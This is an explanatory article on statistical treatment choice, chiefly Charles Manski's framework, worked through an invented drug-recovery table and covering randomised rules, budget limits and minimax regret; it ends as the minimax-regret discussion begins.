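# Choosing treatments by conditional mean outcomes, and the value of observing more covariates

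## The planner's problem and what the planner knows

In economics and statistics, treatment choice is the problem of deciding which members of a varied population should receive which of several treatments. The literature calls the decision-maker a planner, who might be a physician choosing drugs for patients or a judge sentencing offenders. People respond differently to the same treatment, and the planner cannot see in advance how a given person will respond. The planner can see some characteristics of each person, called covariates, such as age, criminal record or a test result. This raises the questions of how the planner should use covariates to choose treatments and how much it is worth to observe more of them. The economist Charles Manski, of Northwestern University, developed the analysis of both questions from the late 1990s onward.

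### Treatments, outcomes and rules

The planner assigns each person in a population exactly one treatment from a finite set. Doing nothing counts as a treatment if the planner may choose it. For every treatment t, each person has a potential outcome y(t), the outcome they would have under t, whether or not they receive it. A patient who could take drug A or drug B therefore has two potential outcomes, y(A) and y(B).

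In *Treatment Effects*, a history of the idea in econometrics, Lieli compares the two potential outcomes to parallel universes that start out identical, except that the person gets the treatment in only one of them. Only one universe comes about, so if a patient took B, nobody can ever record what A would have done for that patient at that moment. Lieli traces the formal idea to Jerzy Neyman's 1923 work on randomised agricultural experiments, and its extension beyond experiments to Donald Rubin's papers of 1974 and 1978. A researcher who looks back at past cases sees one potential outcome per person, but a planner has the harder task of choosing before seeing any.

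The planner observes each person's covariates, written x. Two people with the same x look identical to the planner, who therefore can't systematically treat them differently. A treatment rule is thus a function that assigns a treatment, or a lottery over treatments, to each value of x. With two drugs, A and B, and four possible values of x, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 rules that give everyone with the same covariates the same drug. Manski calls these singleton rules. A planner who observed no covariates would have only two singleton rules, giving everyone A or giving everyone B.

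A planner may observe a characteristic but not be allowed to act on it. For example, a judge can see an offender's gender, but the law may forbid the judge to base a sentence on it. Manski (2005), in *Social Choice with Partial Knowledge of Treatment Response*, therefore lets x stand for the covariates that the planner is permitted to use. A new diagnostic test and a change in the law can thus affect the planner's problem in the same way, by adding a component to x.

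The planner wants to maximise the population mean outcome. In Manski's book this outcome is welfare, which may be the sum of a benefit and a cost, with the cost entered as a negative number in the same units. For a physician, the benefit might be the patient's health after treatment. A judge might consider reoffending and the expense of carrying out the sentence, both of which lower welfare. The planner often knows the costs beforehand but not the benefits. If drug B cost the equivalent of .05 of a recovery for each patient, the planner would subtract .05 from every recovery rate under B and then proceed as before.

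Manski gives an ethical and a practical reason for using the mean. Maximising a population average is the usual utilitarian criterion in public economics, and averages are easy to break into parts and reassemble. Much of what follows relies on the second reason. The first is open to dispute, and Manski does not insist on it. A planner who cared about the gap between the best-off and the worst-off would need a different objective, under which the right treatment for one group could depend on how the other groups fared.

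The set-up also assumes that treatment is "individualistic", meaning that a person's outcome depends on their own treatment and not on anyone else's. This is plausible for painkillers but not for vaccines against infectious disease, because one person's vaccination can protect a neighbour. *Optimal Treatment Assignment Rules on Networked Populations* (2026) is an example of continuing research on such cases. The basic problem also has no overall budget, so giving an expensive drug to one group never prevents the planner from giving it to another.

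### Averages within groups and averages overall

In a hypothetical population, every patient has the same disease and can be given one of two drugs, A or B. The outcome is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise, and both drugs are free, so the mean outcome is the recovery rate. The planner can observe whether each patient is young or old and whether a blood test finds a certain marker. These two covariates divide the population into four groups of equal size.

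**Recovery rates in an invented population**

| Group | Share of population | Under A | Under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, without marker | .25 | .70 | .60 |
| Young, with marker | .25 | .50 | .80 |
| Old, without marker | .25 | .60 | .40 |
| Old, with marker | .25 | .40 | .50 |
| Whole population | 1.00 | .55 | .575 |

Each figure in the first four rows is a conditional mean outcome, E[y(t)|x], which is the average outcome under treatment t among people with covariates x. The entry .70 means that 70 per cent of young patients without the marker would recover if all of them took A. This can differ from the recovery rate among those who took A in the past. If doctors tended to give A to the healthier patients in this group, the past recovery rate would overstate the conditional mean.

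The bottom row follows from the rows above it by the law of iterated expectations. In plain words, the average over a whole population equals the average of the group averages, with each group weighted by its share of the population. In symbols, with P(x) for the share of people who have covariates x,

E[y(t)] = Σ P(x) · E[y(t)|x], summing over all values of x.

Counting patients gives the same answer. Suppose the population has 1,000 patients, 250 in each group. If all of them take A, then 175, 125, 150 and 100 patients recover in the four groups, a total of 550, or .55 of the population. If all of them take B, then 150, 200, 100 and 125 recover, a total of 575, or .575. The groups have equal weights here only because they are the same size.

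The law of iterated expectations also holds when different groups take different drugs. If a rule gives A to some groups and B to others, the planner averages the groups' conditional means, each under the drug that group receives, and weights each group by its share of the population. Manski writes the rule as z(x) and the law as E{y[z(x)]} = E{E{y[z(x)]|x}}.

The table does not show how many patients would recover whichever drug they took. Among young patients without the marker, 70 per cent would recover under A and 60 per cent under B, so that share could be anywhere from 30 to 60 per cent. If it is 30 per cent, another 40 per cent of the group need A in order to recover and the remaining 30 per cent need B. If it is 60 per cent, 10 per cent need A and nobody needs B. An experiment that gives each patient only one drug cannot determine the share, because it depends on both potential outcomes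 of the same person. A planner who cares only about the mean does not need to know it, since the mean outcome of any rule depends only on figures like those in the table.

### Certainty, uncertainty and ambiguity

How well the planner can do depends on how much of this the planner knows. In a 1998 conference paper, *Treatment Choice in Heterogeneous Populations Using Experiments without Covariate Data*, Manski distinguished three states of knowledge.

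Under *certainty*, the planner knows how each person would respond to each treatment. Formally, everyone with the same covariates responds the same way, so a group's average outcome is also each member's outcome. For the invented patients, every recovery rate in the four groups would have to be 0 or 1.

Under *uncertainty*, the planner knows the conditional mean outcomes but not each person's own outcomes. For example, a planner who has the table knows that 70 in 100 young patients without the marker would recover on A, but not whether the next such patient will. Knowing the conditional means is enough to carry out the best available rule, which gives each person the treatment with the highest conditional mean.

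Under *ambiguity*, the planner does not know enough about the conditional means to carry out that rule. Suppose the planner can observe age and marker, but the only evidence on the drugs is a large trial that reported overall recovery rates of .55 for A and .575 for B, without breaking them down by age or marker. These rates fit the population in the table, where A is the better drug for half of the patients. They also fit a population in which all four groups recover at .55 under A and .575 under B, so A is better for no one. The planner cannot tell which population is real, and a larger trial reported in the same way would not help. Manski thought this problem was common in medicine, where physicians have long records on their own patients but journal articles describe trial results only within broad risk groups.

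A planner can avoid ambiguity without knowing the exact conditional means. If the planner knew that one drug was at least as good as the other in every group, but not which drug, the overall rates would be enough to identify it. Manski remarked that researchers often seem to make this kind of assumption without stating it. The assumption is false for the invented patients, and a planner who relied on it would give B to everyone, including the two groups for whom A works better.

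Even the knowledge that Manski classes as "uncertainty" is hard to obtain. The planner must estimate conditional means from people already treated and assume that the new population resembles the old one. Manski makes this assumption in his 2005 book but acknowledges that it is often optimistic. Small samples create a further difficulty.

This use of "uncertainty" is narrower than the everyday one. A doctor who has no idea which drug is better would ordinarily be called uncertain, but in the 1998 paper's terms that doctor faces ambiguity. Uncertainty is closer to the position of a gambler who knows the odds. Manski (1999), in *Treatment Choice under Ambiguity Induced by Inferential Problems*, explained the vocabulary in a footnote. "Ambiguity" appears to come from Daniel Ellsberg, whose experiment asked people to draw a ball from one of two urns, one with a known mix of colours and one with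 an unknown mix. "Uncertainty" once covered cases like the unknown mix too, but later came to describe problems with known probabilities.

Manski has since gone back to the wider sense of "uncertainty". In *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* (2025), he describes a planner as choosing under uncertainty when data and credible assumptions do not reveal which policy is better. His *Acceptance speech* (2026) for a Frontiers of Knowledge award uses the word in the same way. A planner under uncertainty can therefore find the best rule in the 1998 sense of the term, but generally not in the later sense. The 1998 sense is more useful for studying the value of covariates, because observing more of them cannot harm a planner who knows the conditional means but can harm one who does not.

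### From Wald to Manski

The framework descends from the work of the statistician Abraham Wald. In papers of 1939 and 1945 and a treatise of 1950, Wald studied a decision-maker who must act without knowing the true state of the world, but who sees some sample data first. He focused on the statistical decision function, a plan fixed in advance that specifies an action for every possible set of data. He proposed judging such a plan by its average performance over all the samples that might arise.

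Economists knew of this work but mostly did not take it up. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, recounts that Trygve Haavelmo, whose 1944 thesis gave econometrics its probabilistic foundations, thanked Wald warmly and cited several of his papers, but that the field then turned to estimation and hypothesis testing. By the 1960s, research on Wald's programme had largely stopped outside its Bayesian branch. In his lecture slides *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*, Manski suggests that the subject's technical difficulty and a fading interest in decisions as the purpose of data analysis may have been causes, but says he cannot be sure of either.

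Manski came to the subject through a different problem, which he studied in the 1990s: what data can reveal about the effects of treatments when the analyst makes only weak assumptions. He found that the data often fail to show which of two treatments is better on average, however many observations there are. That raised the question of what a planner should do. *Treatment under Ambiguity* (1996), an early answer, contrasts a planner who knows how responses vary with covariates, as economists had conventionally assumed, with a planner who does not. The conference papers of 1998 and 1999 set out the planner's problem in the form given above. In a working paper, also from 1999, Manski credits Stafford with an early, similar discussion in 1985 and defines the value of covariate information as a difference between two attainable means.

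*Designing programs for heterogeneous populations* (2001), a short article in the *American Economic Review*, refers to the value of observing covariates in its subtitle. The 1999 working paper became *Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations* (2004), in which Manski adapted Wald's decision functions to a planner who has covariates and the results of a randomised experiment. The 2005 book brought this work together.

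In *Producing Policy Recommendations*, a review of the econometric work on policy choice, Opocher (2026) dates the current literature from the 2004 article. The set-up has changed little since. *Nonparametric Bayesian Policy Learning* (2026) still starts with two potential outcomes and a set of covariates for each person, and a decision-maker who wants the highest average welfare but can assign treatment based only on what is observable.

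## Why the best rule picks the highest conditional mean

A planner who knows the conditional mean outcomes can do no better than to give each person the treatment with the highest mean outcome among people with the same covariates. Manski (1998) proves this in a few lines, mainly using the law of iterated expectations.

### The proof

Take any singleton rule z(x). By the law of iterated expectations, its population mean outcome is a sum with one term for each value of x:

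E{y[z(x)]} = Σ P(x) · E[y(z(x))|x], summing over all values of x.

The planner cannot change the share P(x). The only thing the planner controls in the term for a given x is the treatment z(x), and that treatment appears in no other term. If the planner changes the drug for old patients with the marker, for example, the contribution of that group changes and the other three stay as they were. The planner can therefore maximise the whole sum by maximising each term separately. The term for x is largest when z(x) is the treatment with the highest E[y(t)|x]. Choosing in this way for every x gives the optimised mean outcome,

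E{max over t of E[y(t)|x]} = Σ P(x) · max over t of E[y(t)|x].

A rule that splits a group at random gives the group a weighted average of its conditional means. This average cannot exceed the highest of them, so the result covers randomised rules too.

In the invented population, the best rule gives A to everyone without the marker and B to everyone with it. Its mean outcome is .25 × (.70 + .80 + .60 + .50) = .65, so 650 patients in 1,000 recover, compared with 575 if everyone takes B.

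The same sum gives the loss from any other rule. Each group that gets the wrong drug lowers the overall recovery rate by the group's share of the population times the gap between its two recovery rates. Giving B to everyone is wrong for the two groups without the marker, so it lowers the overall rate by .25 × .10 + .25 × .20 = .075, from .65 to .575. The worst of the 16 singleton rules gives every group the wrong drug and has an overall recovery rate of .475.

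If two treatments tie for the highest mean in some group, the planner can give that group either treatment or any mixture of them without changing the population mean, so several rules are optimal. If every group has a single best treatment, there is only one optimal rule.

The proof also holds for more than two treatments. Suppose a third drug, C, cures 65 per cent of patients in every group, which gives it a higher overall recovery rate than A or B. Three drugs and four groups allow 81 singleton rules, but the planner can find the best one by picking the largest of the three numbers in each row of the table. Young patients still get A without the marker and B with it, but both groups of old patients now get C. The mean rises to .70, whereas giving C to everyone would leave it at .65.

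### What the planner does not need to know

As with the invented patients, the planner does not need to know how any individual would respond to both treatments. *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (Dawid and Senn, 2023) gives an example in which 49 per cent of patients with the same covariates recover with treatment and 21 per cent recover without it. The treatment might harm nobody, or it might prevent as many as 21 per cent from recovering. In both cases the planner should treat everyone, because this produces 28 more recoveries per 100 patients than treating no one.

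Dawid and Senn also consider a doctor who knows how recovery varies with some characteristic but cannot observe that characteristic in the patient being treated. Guessing its value does not help, because the doctor would have to average over the possible values, which gives the recovery rate among all patients.

The planner also does not need to know the exact conditional means, only which one is highest, and does not need a test of statistical significance. Medical researchers usually treat one drug as standard care and recommend a new one only if the data reject the hypothesis that it is no better. Suppose A is standard care, and in a trial on old patients with the marker, 40 of 100 recover on A and 50 of 100 on B. A one-sided test gives a p-value of about .08, above the usual limit of .05, so doctors would stay with A although the evidence favours B. A planner who knew that the true means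 were .40 and .50 would choose B.

Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, gives three reasons why hypothesis tests are a poor guide to treatment. Researchers conventionally accept a 5 per cent chance of wrongly adopting the new treatment but a 10 to 20 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting it, and the theory of testing does not justify the difference. The tests also do not account for how much patients lose when the choice is wrong. Finally, the standard theory compares only two treatments, while doctors often choose among several. How a planner with a small sample should choose instead is a separate problem.

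### Treating those at highest risk and those who gain most

The best rule depends on the difference between the conditional means with and without the treatment. Doctors and public agencies often give a treatment first to the people at highest risk instead. *A Conformal Selection Framework for Individual Treatment Beneficiaries with Auxiliary External Data* (2026) distinguishes the two approaches with the questions "Who is high-risk?" and "Who benefits more from treatment?"

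The patients at highest risk may not be the ones who gain most from B. Suppose A is standard care for the 1,000 invented patients and the planner has only 250 doses of B. Old patients with the marker are at the highest risk, since 60 per cent of them fail to recover on A. Giving them the doses adds 25 recoveries. Only 50 per cent of young patients with the marker fail to recover on A, but giving them the doses adds 75 recoveries. Dawid and Senn show that a planner with a limited supply should rank patients by the average effect in their group and treat nobody for whom that effect is negative.

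Ranking groups by risk gives the same order as ranking them by average benefit if a preventive treatment helps only people who would otherwise fall ill and prevents the same proportion of cases in every group. *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness* (2026) makes the first assumption. Under it, the average benefit is the risk of illness without treatment multiplied by the proportion of cases that treatment prevents. If treatment prevents a quarter of cases in every group, a group with a 40 per cent risk gains 10 percentage points and a group with an 8 per cent risk gains 2. But if treatment prevents three quarters of cases in a group with a 20 per cent risk, that group gains 15 points and should come first.

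In practice, risk can be a poor guide to benefit. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) discusses a model by Black and colleagues (2003) that predicts how long people claiming unemployment benefit will stay out of work. The model improved on earlier ones, but the predicted duration was generally unrelated to how much people gained from the services offered. There are still reasons to go by risk, since the public may feel that those in greatest need deserve help first, and risk is much easier to estimate than the effect of treatment. Neither reason contradicts the proof, because the first replaces the mean with another objective and the second applies to a planner who does not know the conditional means.

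### A threshold on the probability of illness

In one of Manski's main medical examples, a doctor must choose between surveillance and aggressive treatment for a patient who may develop a disease. For a woman at risk of breast cancer, surveillance might mean regular mammograms and examinations, and aggressive treatment might mean a preventive drug or a mastectomy. A doctor can sometimes make this choice knowing only the patient's risk of disease.

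Suppose first that aggressive treatment always prevents the disease. Let p(x) be the probability that a patient with covariates x falls ill under surveillance. Welfare is 1 for a patient who stays healthy under surveillance and 0 for one who falls ill. A patient who has aggressive treatment stays healthy but suffers its side effects, so welfare is .9. The conditional means are

- surveillance: [1 − p(x)] · 1 + p(x) · 0 = 1 − p(x)
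- aggressive treatment: .9

Aggressive treatment is better when .9 is greater than 1 − p(x), which means when the probability of illness is above 10 per cent. At exactly 10 per cent the two options tie. For other welfare figures, the threshold is

p* = (healthy under surveillance − healthy under aggressive treatment) / (healthy under surveillance − ill under surveillance).

The numerator is the welfare lost when aggressive treatment is given to a patient who would have stayed healthy without it, and the denominator is the welfare lost to illness. A patient who minds the side effects more, and whose welfare under aggressive treatment is .8, has a threshold of 20 per cent, so two patients with the same risk may need different care.

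The doctor can make this choice from risk alone because the gain from aggressive treatment is .9 − [1 − p(x)] = p(x) − .10, which rises one for one with risk. The doctor only needs to know whether the risk is above or below 10 per cent, so patients with risks of 30 and 60 per cent both get aggressive treatment. Precision matters most near the threshold, where choosing the wrong treatment reduces expected welfare only slightly. Surveillance instead of aggressive treatment lowers expected welfare from .90 to .88 for a patient with a 12 per cent risk, and from .90 to .40 for a patient with a 60 per cent risk.

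Manski also considers a disease that aggressive treatment cannot prevent but can make milder. The threshold is then the welfare loss from treatment for a patient who stays healthy, divided by the sum of that loss and the welfare gain for a patient who falls ill. If aggressive treatment raises the welfare of an ill patient from 0 to .3 and the other figures stay the same, the threshold is .1 / (.1 + .3) = 25 per cent. When treatment prevents only some cases, the doctor generally has to compare the two expected values directly, using the probability of illness under each option.

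### Deciding for each group separately

The proof works because one group's treatment does not affect any other group's term in the sum. Manski calls this property separability and traces it to three assumptions: the planner has a utilitarian objective, the options for one group do not depend on what other groups receive, and one person's treatment does not affect another person's outcome.

A shared budget violates the second assumption. Without a limit, the planner would give drug B to all 500 patients with the marker. With only 250 doses, the planner gives them to the young patients, who gain more, and the old ones go without even though B is better for them too. If the population had no young patients with the marker, the old ones would get the doses. A budget matters only when the best rule without a limit would exceed it. When a supply runs out partway through a group, the planner may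 have to draw lots.

Requiring a simple rule can link the choices for different groups in the same way. *Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare* (Fan, Qi and Xu, 2026) describes a new diabetes drug that helps the low-risk majority a great deal but harms some high-risk patients. If the planner can choose only from a limited set of rules, the one with the highest mean may give the drug to most people, including high-risk patients it harms.

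The third assumption fails when one person's treatment affects another person's outcome. *Optimal Treatment Assignment Rules on Networked Populations* gives the example of a planner with one insecticide-treated bed net for two households in a village with malaria. The net helps a household within 250 metres of vegetation, where mosquitoes breed. Farther away, side effects such as skin irritation outweigh the household's own benefit. If both households are beyond 250 metres and too far apart for mosquitoes to fly between them, the planner should give the net to neither. If mosquitoes can fly between them, a net in one household also protects the other, so the planner may do better to give it out even when both are slightly beyond 250 metres. The best choice for a household therefore depends on whether it has a neighbour within mosquito range.

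Ananth also shows that the planner may have to treat similar people differently. Four people form a ring, and each has two neighbours. A person who receives the treatment gains 1 if exactly one neighbour also receives it and loses 1 otherwise. Untreated people neither gain nor lose. The best plan treats two neighbours, each of whom gains 1, so the mean is .5. A person-by-person rule cannot produce this plan, because people on opposite sides of the ring have the same neighbours and the same covariates, so the rule must treat both or neither. Everyone treated loses 1 whether the rule treats one opposite pair or all four people. The best person-by-person rule therefore treats nobody, and its mean is 0.

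Ananth measured the loss in a more realistic setting by simulating populations of five, using networks and estimated responses from experimental data on villages. The best person-by-person rule fell short of the best joint plan by 0.3 to 18.3 per cent, depending on how many treatments were available. The loss was smallest when there were enough treatments for everyone who should have one.

### Objections to maximising a mean

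The utilitarian objective is the most contested of the three assumptions, and is often criticized for ignoring who gains and who loses. If the other two assumptions hold, this criticism is weaker for differences between groups, because the best rule already gives each group the treatment with the highest mean for that group. No other rule could raise any group's mean. For example, a planner who counted each recovery among old patients twice would double two terms of the sum but still choose the same drugs.

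A planner who objected to the gap between groups would choose a different rule. Under the best rule, recovery rates run from .50 for old patients with the marker to .80 for young patients with it. Moving the young patients with the marker from B to A would narrow the range to between .50 and .70, but it would also mean 75 fewer recoveries per 1,000 patients and would not raise any group's recovery rate.

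Differences within a group are harder to ignore when outcomes vary by degree. Suppose one job programme leaves everyone in a group earning 5 units, while a second leaves half earning 2 and half earning 10. The second has the higher mean, 6 against 5, but a planner who dislikes inequality might prefer the first.

The usual reply is that the planner can maximise the mean of a concave function of outcomes, which values an extra unit less for people who already have more. Manski and Mullahy (2025), in *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?*, describe an inequality-averse utilitarian this way, with a more concave function expressing stronger aversion. The uneven programme still has the higher mean if the planner uses the square root of earnings (2.29 against 2.24), but the steady programme does if the planner uses the natural logarithm (1.61 against 1.50). The proof still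 holds with the transformed outcome in place of y(t), and the planner can still decide for each group separately.

This reply makes no difference when the outcome takes only two values, as recovery does, because any increasing function ranks recovery rates in the same order. It also does not allow for people who care how others fare. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) represents such people by letting each person's welfare depend on the distribution of circumstances in the whole population. One person's treatment can then affect everyone's welfare, so separability can fail even for a utilitarian planner.

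Other objectives replace the population mean. Fan and colleagues maximise "α-expected welfare", the average outcome among the worst-off fraction α of the population. This equals the population mean when α is 1 and approaches the outcome of the worst-off person as α approaches 0, in line with John Rawls's principle of giving priority to the least advantaged.

Under this objective, the best treatment for one group can depend on how another group is doing, even if the first group's response to each treatment stays the same. Suppose the group in the job-programme example is half of the population and α is one half. If everyone in the other half earns 20, the worst-off half is the group itself, and the uneven programme is better because it gives the group an average of 6 rather than 5. If everyone in the other half earns 4, the steady programme is better because it leaves the worst-off half with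 an average of 4 rather than 3. The average under the uneven programme is only 3 because the worst-off half then includes the people earning 2 but not those earning 10.

Fan and colleagues show that the groups affect one another only through a single cutoff, η. In symbols, α-expected welfare is

max over η of { η − E[max(η − y, 0)] / α },

where y is a person's outcome under the rule. Once the cutoff is fixed, the planner gives each group the treatment with the smaller average shortfall below it. But the right cutoff depends on the outcomes of the whole population.

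Fan and colleagues applied the method to 9,223 applicants to a US job-training programme, using rules that offer training according to a linear score of education and past earnings. The rule with the highest mean gave the worst-off quarter average earnings 14.6 per cent lower than the rule designed for that quarter did. The rule designed for the worst-off quarter lowered the population mean by only 5.4 per cent. They conclude that policymakers who want more equality should choose a small α. The trade-off looks less attractive in dollars, because the rule for the worst-off quarter raises that quarter's average by $78, from $453 to $531, but lowers the population mean by $900, from $16,673 to $15,773. The standard errors of the quarter's two averages, $41 and $47, are also large compared with the $78 difference.

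Fan and colleagues compare α-expected welfare with an alternative, a Gini welfare function, which gives more weight to people the lower they rank. α-expected welfare gives everyone in the worst-off fraction the same weight, so moving money from one of them to another who has less does not change it. Manski and Mullahy study a planner who maximises a quantile, such as the welfare of the person a quarter of the way up the distribution. This requires only a ranking of welfare levels, not a measure of how much better one level is than another. Clinical trials that compare median survival times already use a quantile in effect. But Fan and colleagues point out that a quantile ignores how badly off the people below it are.

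All these objectives depend only on the distribution of outcomes under each treatment, so a randomised experiment can provide the information they require. Objectives that depend on individual gains and losses require more information. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024), in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, develop welfare measures from the quantiles of individual effects, which in a treatment problem involve both potential outcomes of the same person.

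The principle "do no harm" raises the same difficulty. According to *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities* (2022), it implies that causing the death of a patient who would have survived untreated is worse than failing to save one whom treatment would have saved. In Dawid and Senn's example, if treatment prevents a share h of patients from recovering, it cures a share .28 + h. If the planner counts each harmed patient λ times as heavily as each cured one, treatment is right when .28 + h is greater than λh. For λ = 2 this is always true, since h cannot exceed .21. For λ = 3 it is true only if h is below .14, and an experiment that gives each patient one treatment cannot show whether h is that low. The paper therefore looks for rules that keep the largest possible loss small.

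Judea Pearl and his collaborators want treatment decisions to take account of the probabilities of benefit and harm. Dawid and Senn reject this approach in an article responding to them. Any rule that departs from the highest conditional mean produces fewer recoveries, which Dawid and Senn find hard to regard as ethical. They also doubt that it is meaningful to ask what would have happened to a patient under the other treatment, unless the world is fully deterministic. Another response, *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024), argues that analyses of potential outcomes and of experimental quantities always agree on whether a treatment is harmful if both use the same information.

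Neither response proves that a planner should give harm no extra weight, because that is a moral question. But a planner who gives harm some extra weight may still reach the same decision. In Dawid and Senn's example, treating everyone remains the best choice for any λ below .49/.21, or about 2.3.

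## What randomised rules add

A planner who knows the conditional means and has enough of every treatment gains nothing from a lottery. A lottery can be strictly better when treatments are scarce or when the planner does not know the means.

### Shares and random numbers

Manski describes a rule by the share z(t,x) of people with covariates x who receive treatment t. For each x, the shares sum to 1. A singleton rule gives everyone with the same covariates the same treatment. Any other rule is randomised, or "fractional". For example, splitting the young patients with the marker evenly between treatments A and B means z(A,x) = z(B,x) = .5.

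Because chance decides who gets which drug, the patients on each drug are on average like the whole group. The group's mean outcome is therefore Σ z(t,x) · E[y(t)|x], summing over treatments. Write M(x) for the highest conditional mean in the group. Since the shares sum to one,

M(x) − Σ z(t,x) · E[y(t)|x] = Σ z(t,x) · {M(x) − E[y(t)|x]}.

Each term on the right is a share multiplied by a treatment's shortfall from the best one. Neither factor can be negative, so a lottery lowers the group's mean unless it only assigns treatments that tie for best.

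Among young patients with the marker, 50 per cent recover under A and 80 per cent under B, so an even split gives a recovery rate of .5 × .50 + .5 × .80 = .65 instead of .80. In a group of 250, the expected number of recoveries falls from 200 to 162.5. The group is a quarter of the population, so the population mean falls by .0375.

A planner can also create a lottery by adding a random number to the covariates. Luedtke and van der Laan (2016), in *Optimal Individualized Treatments in Resource-Limited Settings*, describe a clinic that draws a number u for each arriving patient and applies a fixed rule to u and the patient's covariates. If u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the rule "B if u is below .5, otherwise A" produces the even split.

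The number u is formally a covariate, but observing it has no value. The clinic draws it without reference to the patient, so E[y(t)|x,u] = E[y(t)|x]. Young patients with the marker recover at a rate of .50 under A and .80 under B whether u is .1 or .9. B is the better drug for them at every value of u, so the planner has no reason to act on u. The blood test is useful because the better drug for a young patient depends on its result.

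The clinic could also toss a single coin to choose one treatment for the whole group. The expected recovery rate would still be .65, but the actual rate would be either .50 or .80. In *Fractional Treatment Rules for Social Diversification of Indivisible Private Risks*, Manski (2005) calls this a mixed strategy, to distinguish it from a fractional rule, which fixes the share of people on each treatment. The two have the same expected mean outcome, but a planner has reason to prefer fixed shares if supply is limited or if the planner wants to avoid very bad results for the population as a whole.

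### When there is not enough for everyone

The proof that lotteries cannot help assumes that the planner can give every member of a group the best treatment. Suppose instead that there is only enough drug B for 40 per cent of the invented population. B is better for everyone with the marker, but they make up 50 per cent of the population.

With 400 doses of B for 1,000 patients, a planner who may not split groups can give B to only one group. The best choice is the young patients with the marker, which gives a population mean of .625 and leaves 150 doses unused. If the planner may split groups, those 150 doses can go to a random 60 per cent of the 250 old patients with the marker. Each dose raises the recipient's chance of recovery by .10, so the mean rises to .64, or 15 more recoveries per 1,000 patients.

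As in the earlier example of a limited supply, the planner treats groups in order of their average gain, but now holds a lottery in the group where the supply runs out. Luedtke and van der Laan point out that the best randomised rule is always at least as good as the best singleton rule, since a singleton rule is a randomised rule that ignores u. The best randomised rule is also easier to find. Choosing whole groups to fit a limited supply is a version of the knapsack problem, which is to choose items to pack under a weight limit, and with many groups the planner may have to compare a great many combinations. Suppose one group is 30 per cent of a population and gains .30 from treatment, two others are 20 per cent each and gain .25, and the planner can treat 40 per cent. If groups must stay whole, starting with the group that gains most raises the mean by only .09, while treating the other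 two raises it by .10. If the planner can split groups, going down the ranking is always best, and here it raises the mean by .115.

The lottery should cover only the group at the margin. If the planner allocated the 400 doses of B by lot across the whole invented population, the mean would be .56, far below .64, because many doses would go to patients who do better on A. Bhattacharya and Dupas, in *Inferring Welfare Maximizing Treatment Assignment under Budget Constraints*, estimated a loss of this kind from an experiment with subsidies for anti-malaria bed nets in Western Kenya. Allocating the subsidies by wealth, presence of children and possession of a bank account raised subsidy use by about 17 percentage points compared with purely random allocation.

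When treating some people costs more than treating others, the planner should rank groups by the average gain per unit of cost. Kalashnov, Munro and colleagues (2021), in *Treatment Allocation under Uncertain Costs*, give the example of a hospital with too few intensive-care beds. Patients of one type are 10 percentage points more likely to survive if admitted, but stay 20 days. Patients of another type are 5 points more likely to survive, but stay 5 days. For every 100 beds, admitting only the first type saves an average of 0.5 lives a day, while admitting only the second saves one.

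Kalashnov and colleagues also show that the lottery is unnecessary when the ranking score varies continuously. No sizeable group then shares the same score, so the planner can treat everyone above a cutoff and nobody below it. The lottery among old patients with the marker is useful only because the planner cannot tell them apart. If a further test showed which of them would gain more from B, the planner could give those patients the remaining doses.

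The ranking depends on the planner being free to leave doses unused. In *Optimal Treatment Assignment Rules under Capacity Constraints*, Sunada and Izumi (2026) study a planner who must treat a fixed share of the population, such as a school authority that has to hand out all its vouchers. If the planner in the invented population had to give B to exactly 60 per cent, a tenth of the population would receive B even though A was better for them. The best rule would choose this tenth from the young patients without the marker, because they lose less from B than the old ones do, and it would again need a lottery to choose among them.

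### When social welfare is not linear in the mean

So far the planner has valued every extra recovery equally. In his work on fractional rules, Manski considers a planner whose social welfare is f(mean outcome), where f is increasing but may be curved. This planner averages outcomes and then applies f, rather than applying a concave function to each person's outcome and then averaging. The shape of f matters only when the planner is unsure of the rules' mean outcomes, because if the means are known, the rule with the highest mean also has the highest f.

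Manski uses the example of an invented disease, x-pox, that kills everyone who does not receive effective treatment. There are two treatments, a and b. One saves everyone who takes it and the other saves no one. Treatment a is the effective one with probability .3 and b with probability .7. If the planner gives b to a share δ of the population, the survival rate is δ with probability .7 and 1 − δ with probability .3.

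- If welfare equals the survival rate, its expected value is .7δ + .3(1 − δ), which is highest at δ = 1. Everyone should receive b.
- If welfare is the logarithm of the survival rate, its expected value is .7 log(δ) + .3 log(1 − δ), which is highest at δ = .7. The planner should give b to 70 per cent and a to 30 per cent.

The logarithm falls without limit as the survival rate approaches zero, so the second planner will not accept any risk that everyone dies. Splitting the population between treatments removes that risk because some people are then certain to survive, whereas a single coin toss for the whole population would not.

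This protection lowers each person's chance of survival from .70, if everyone takes b, to .7 × .7 + .3 × .3 = .58 under the 70:30 split. Manski notes that people choosing for themselves would all take b. The case for the split therefore depends on whether the population's survival matters in a way that individual chances of survival do not capture. That is plausible when the alternative is extinction, but much less so for most medical treatments.

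Milder uncertainty can also lead to a split. Suppose drug A has a known recovery rate of .5, while a new drug B has a rate of either .3 or .8, with equal probability. B's expected rate is .55, so a planner who maximises the expected recovery rate gives B to everyone. A planner who maximises the expected logarithm of that rate gives B to about 42 per cent. Manski proves that if B's expected rate were no higher than A's, a planner with any strictly concave f would give B to no one.

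Manski found no earlier work in public economics that treated welfare as a nonlinear function f of a population mean. He attributes this to the usual assumption that planners know how people respond to treatment. He offers no general rule for choosing f.

### Ambiguity and minimax regret

A planner may have good reason to split a population even if welfare is linear in the mean. Suppose again that A has a known recovery rate of .5, but the planner knows only that B's rate lies between .3 and .8. The planner has no probabilities for the values in that range and cannot tell which drug is better.

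One way to choose a rule is the minimax-regret criterion, which Leonard Savage proposed in 1951. A rule's regret in a given state of the world is the best mean outcome attainable in that state minus the rule's mean outcome. The planner finds each rule's largest regret across all possible states and chooses the rule for which this maximum is smallest.

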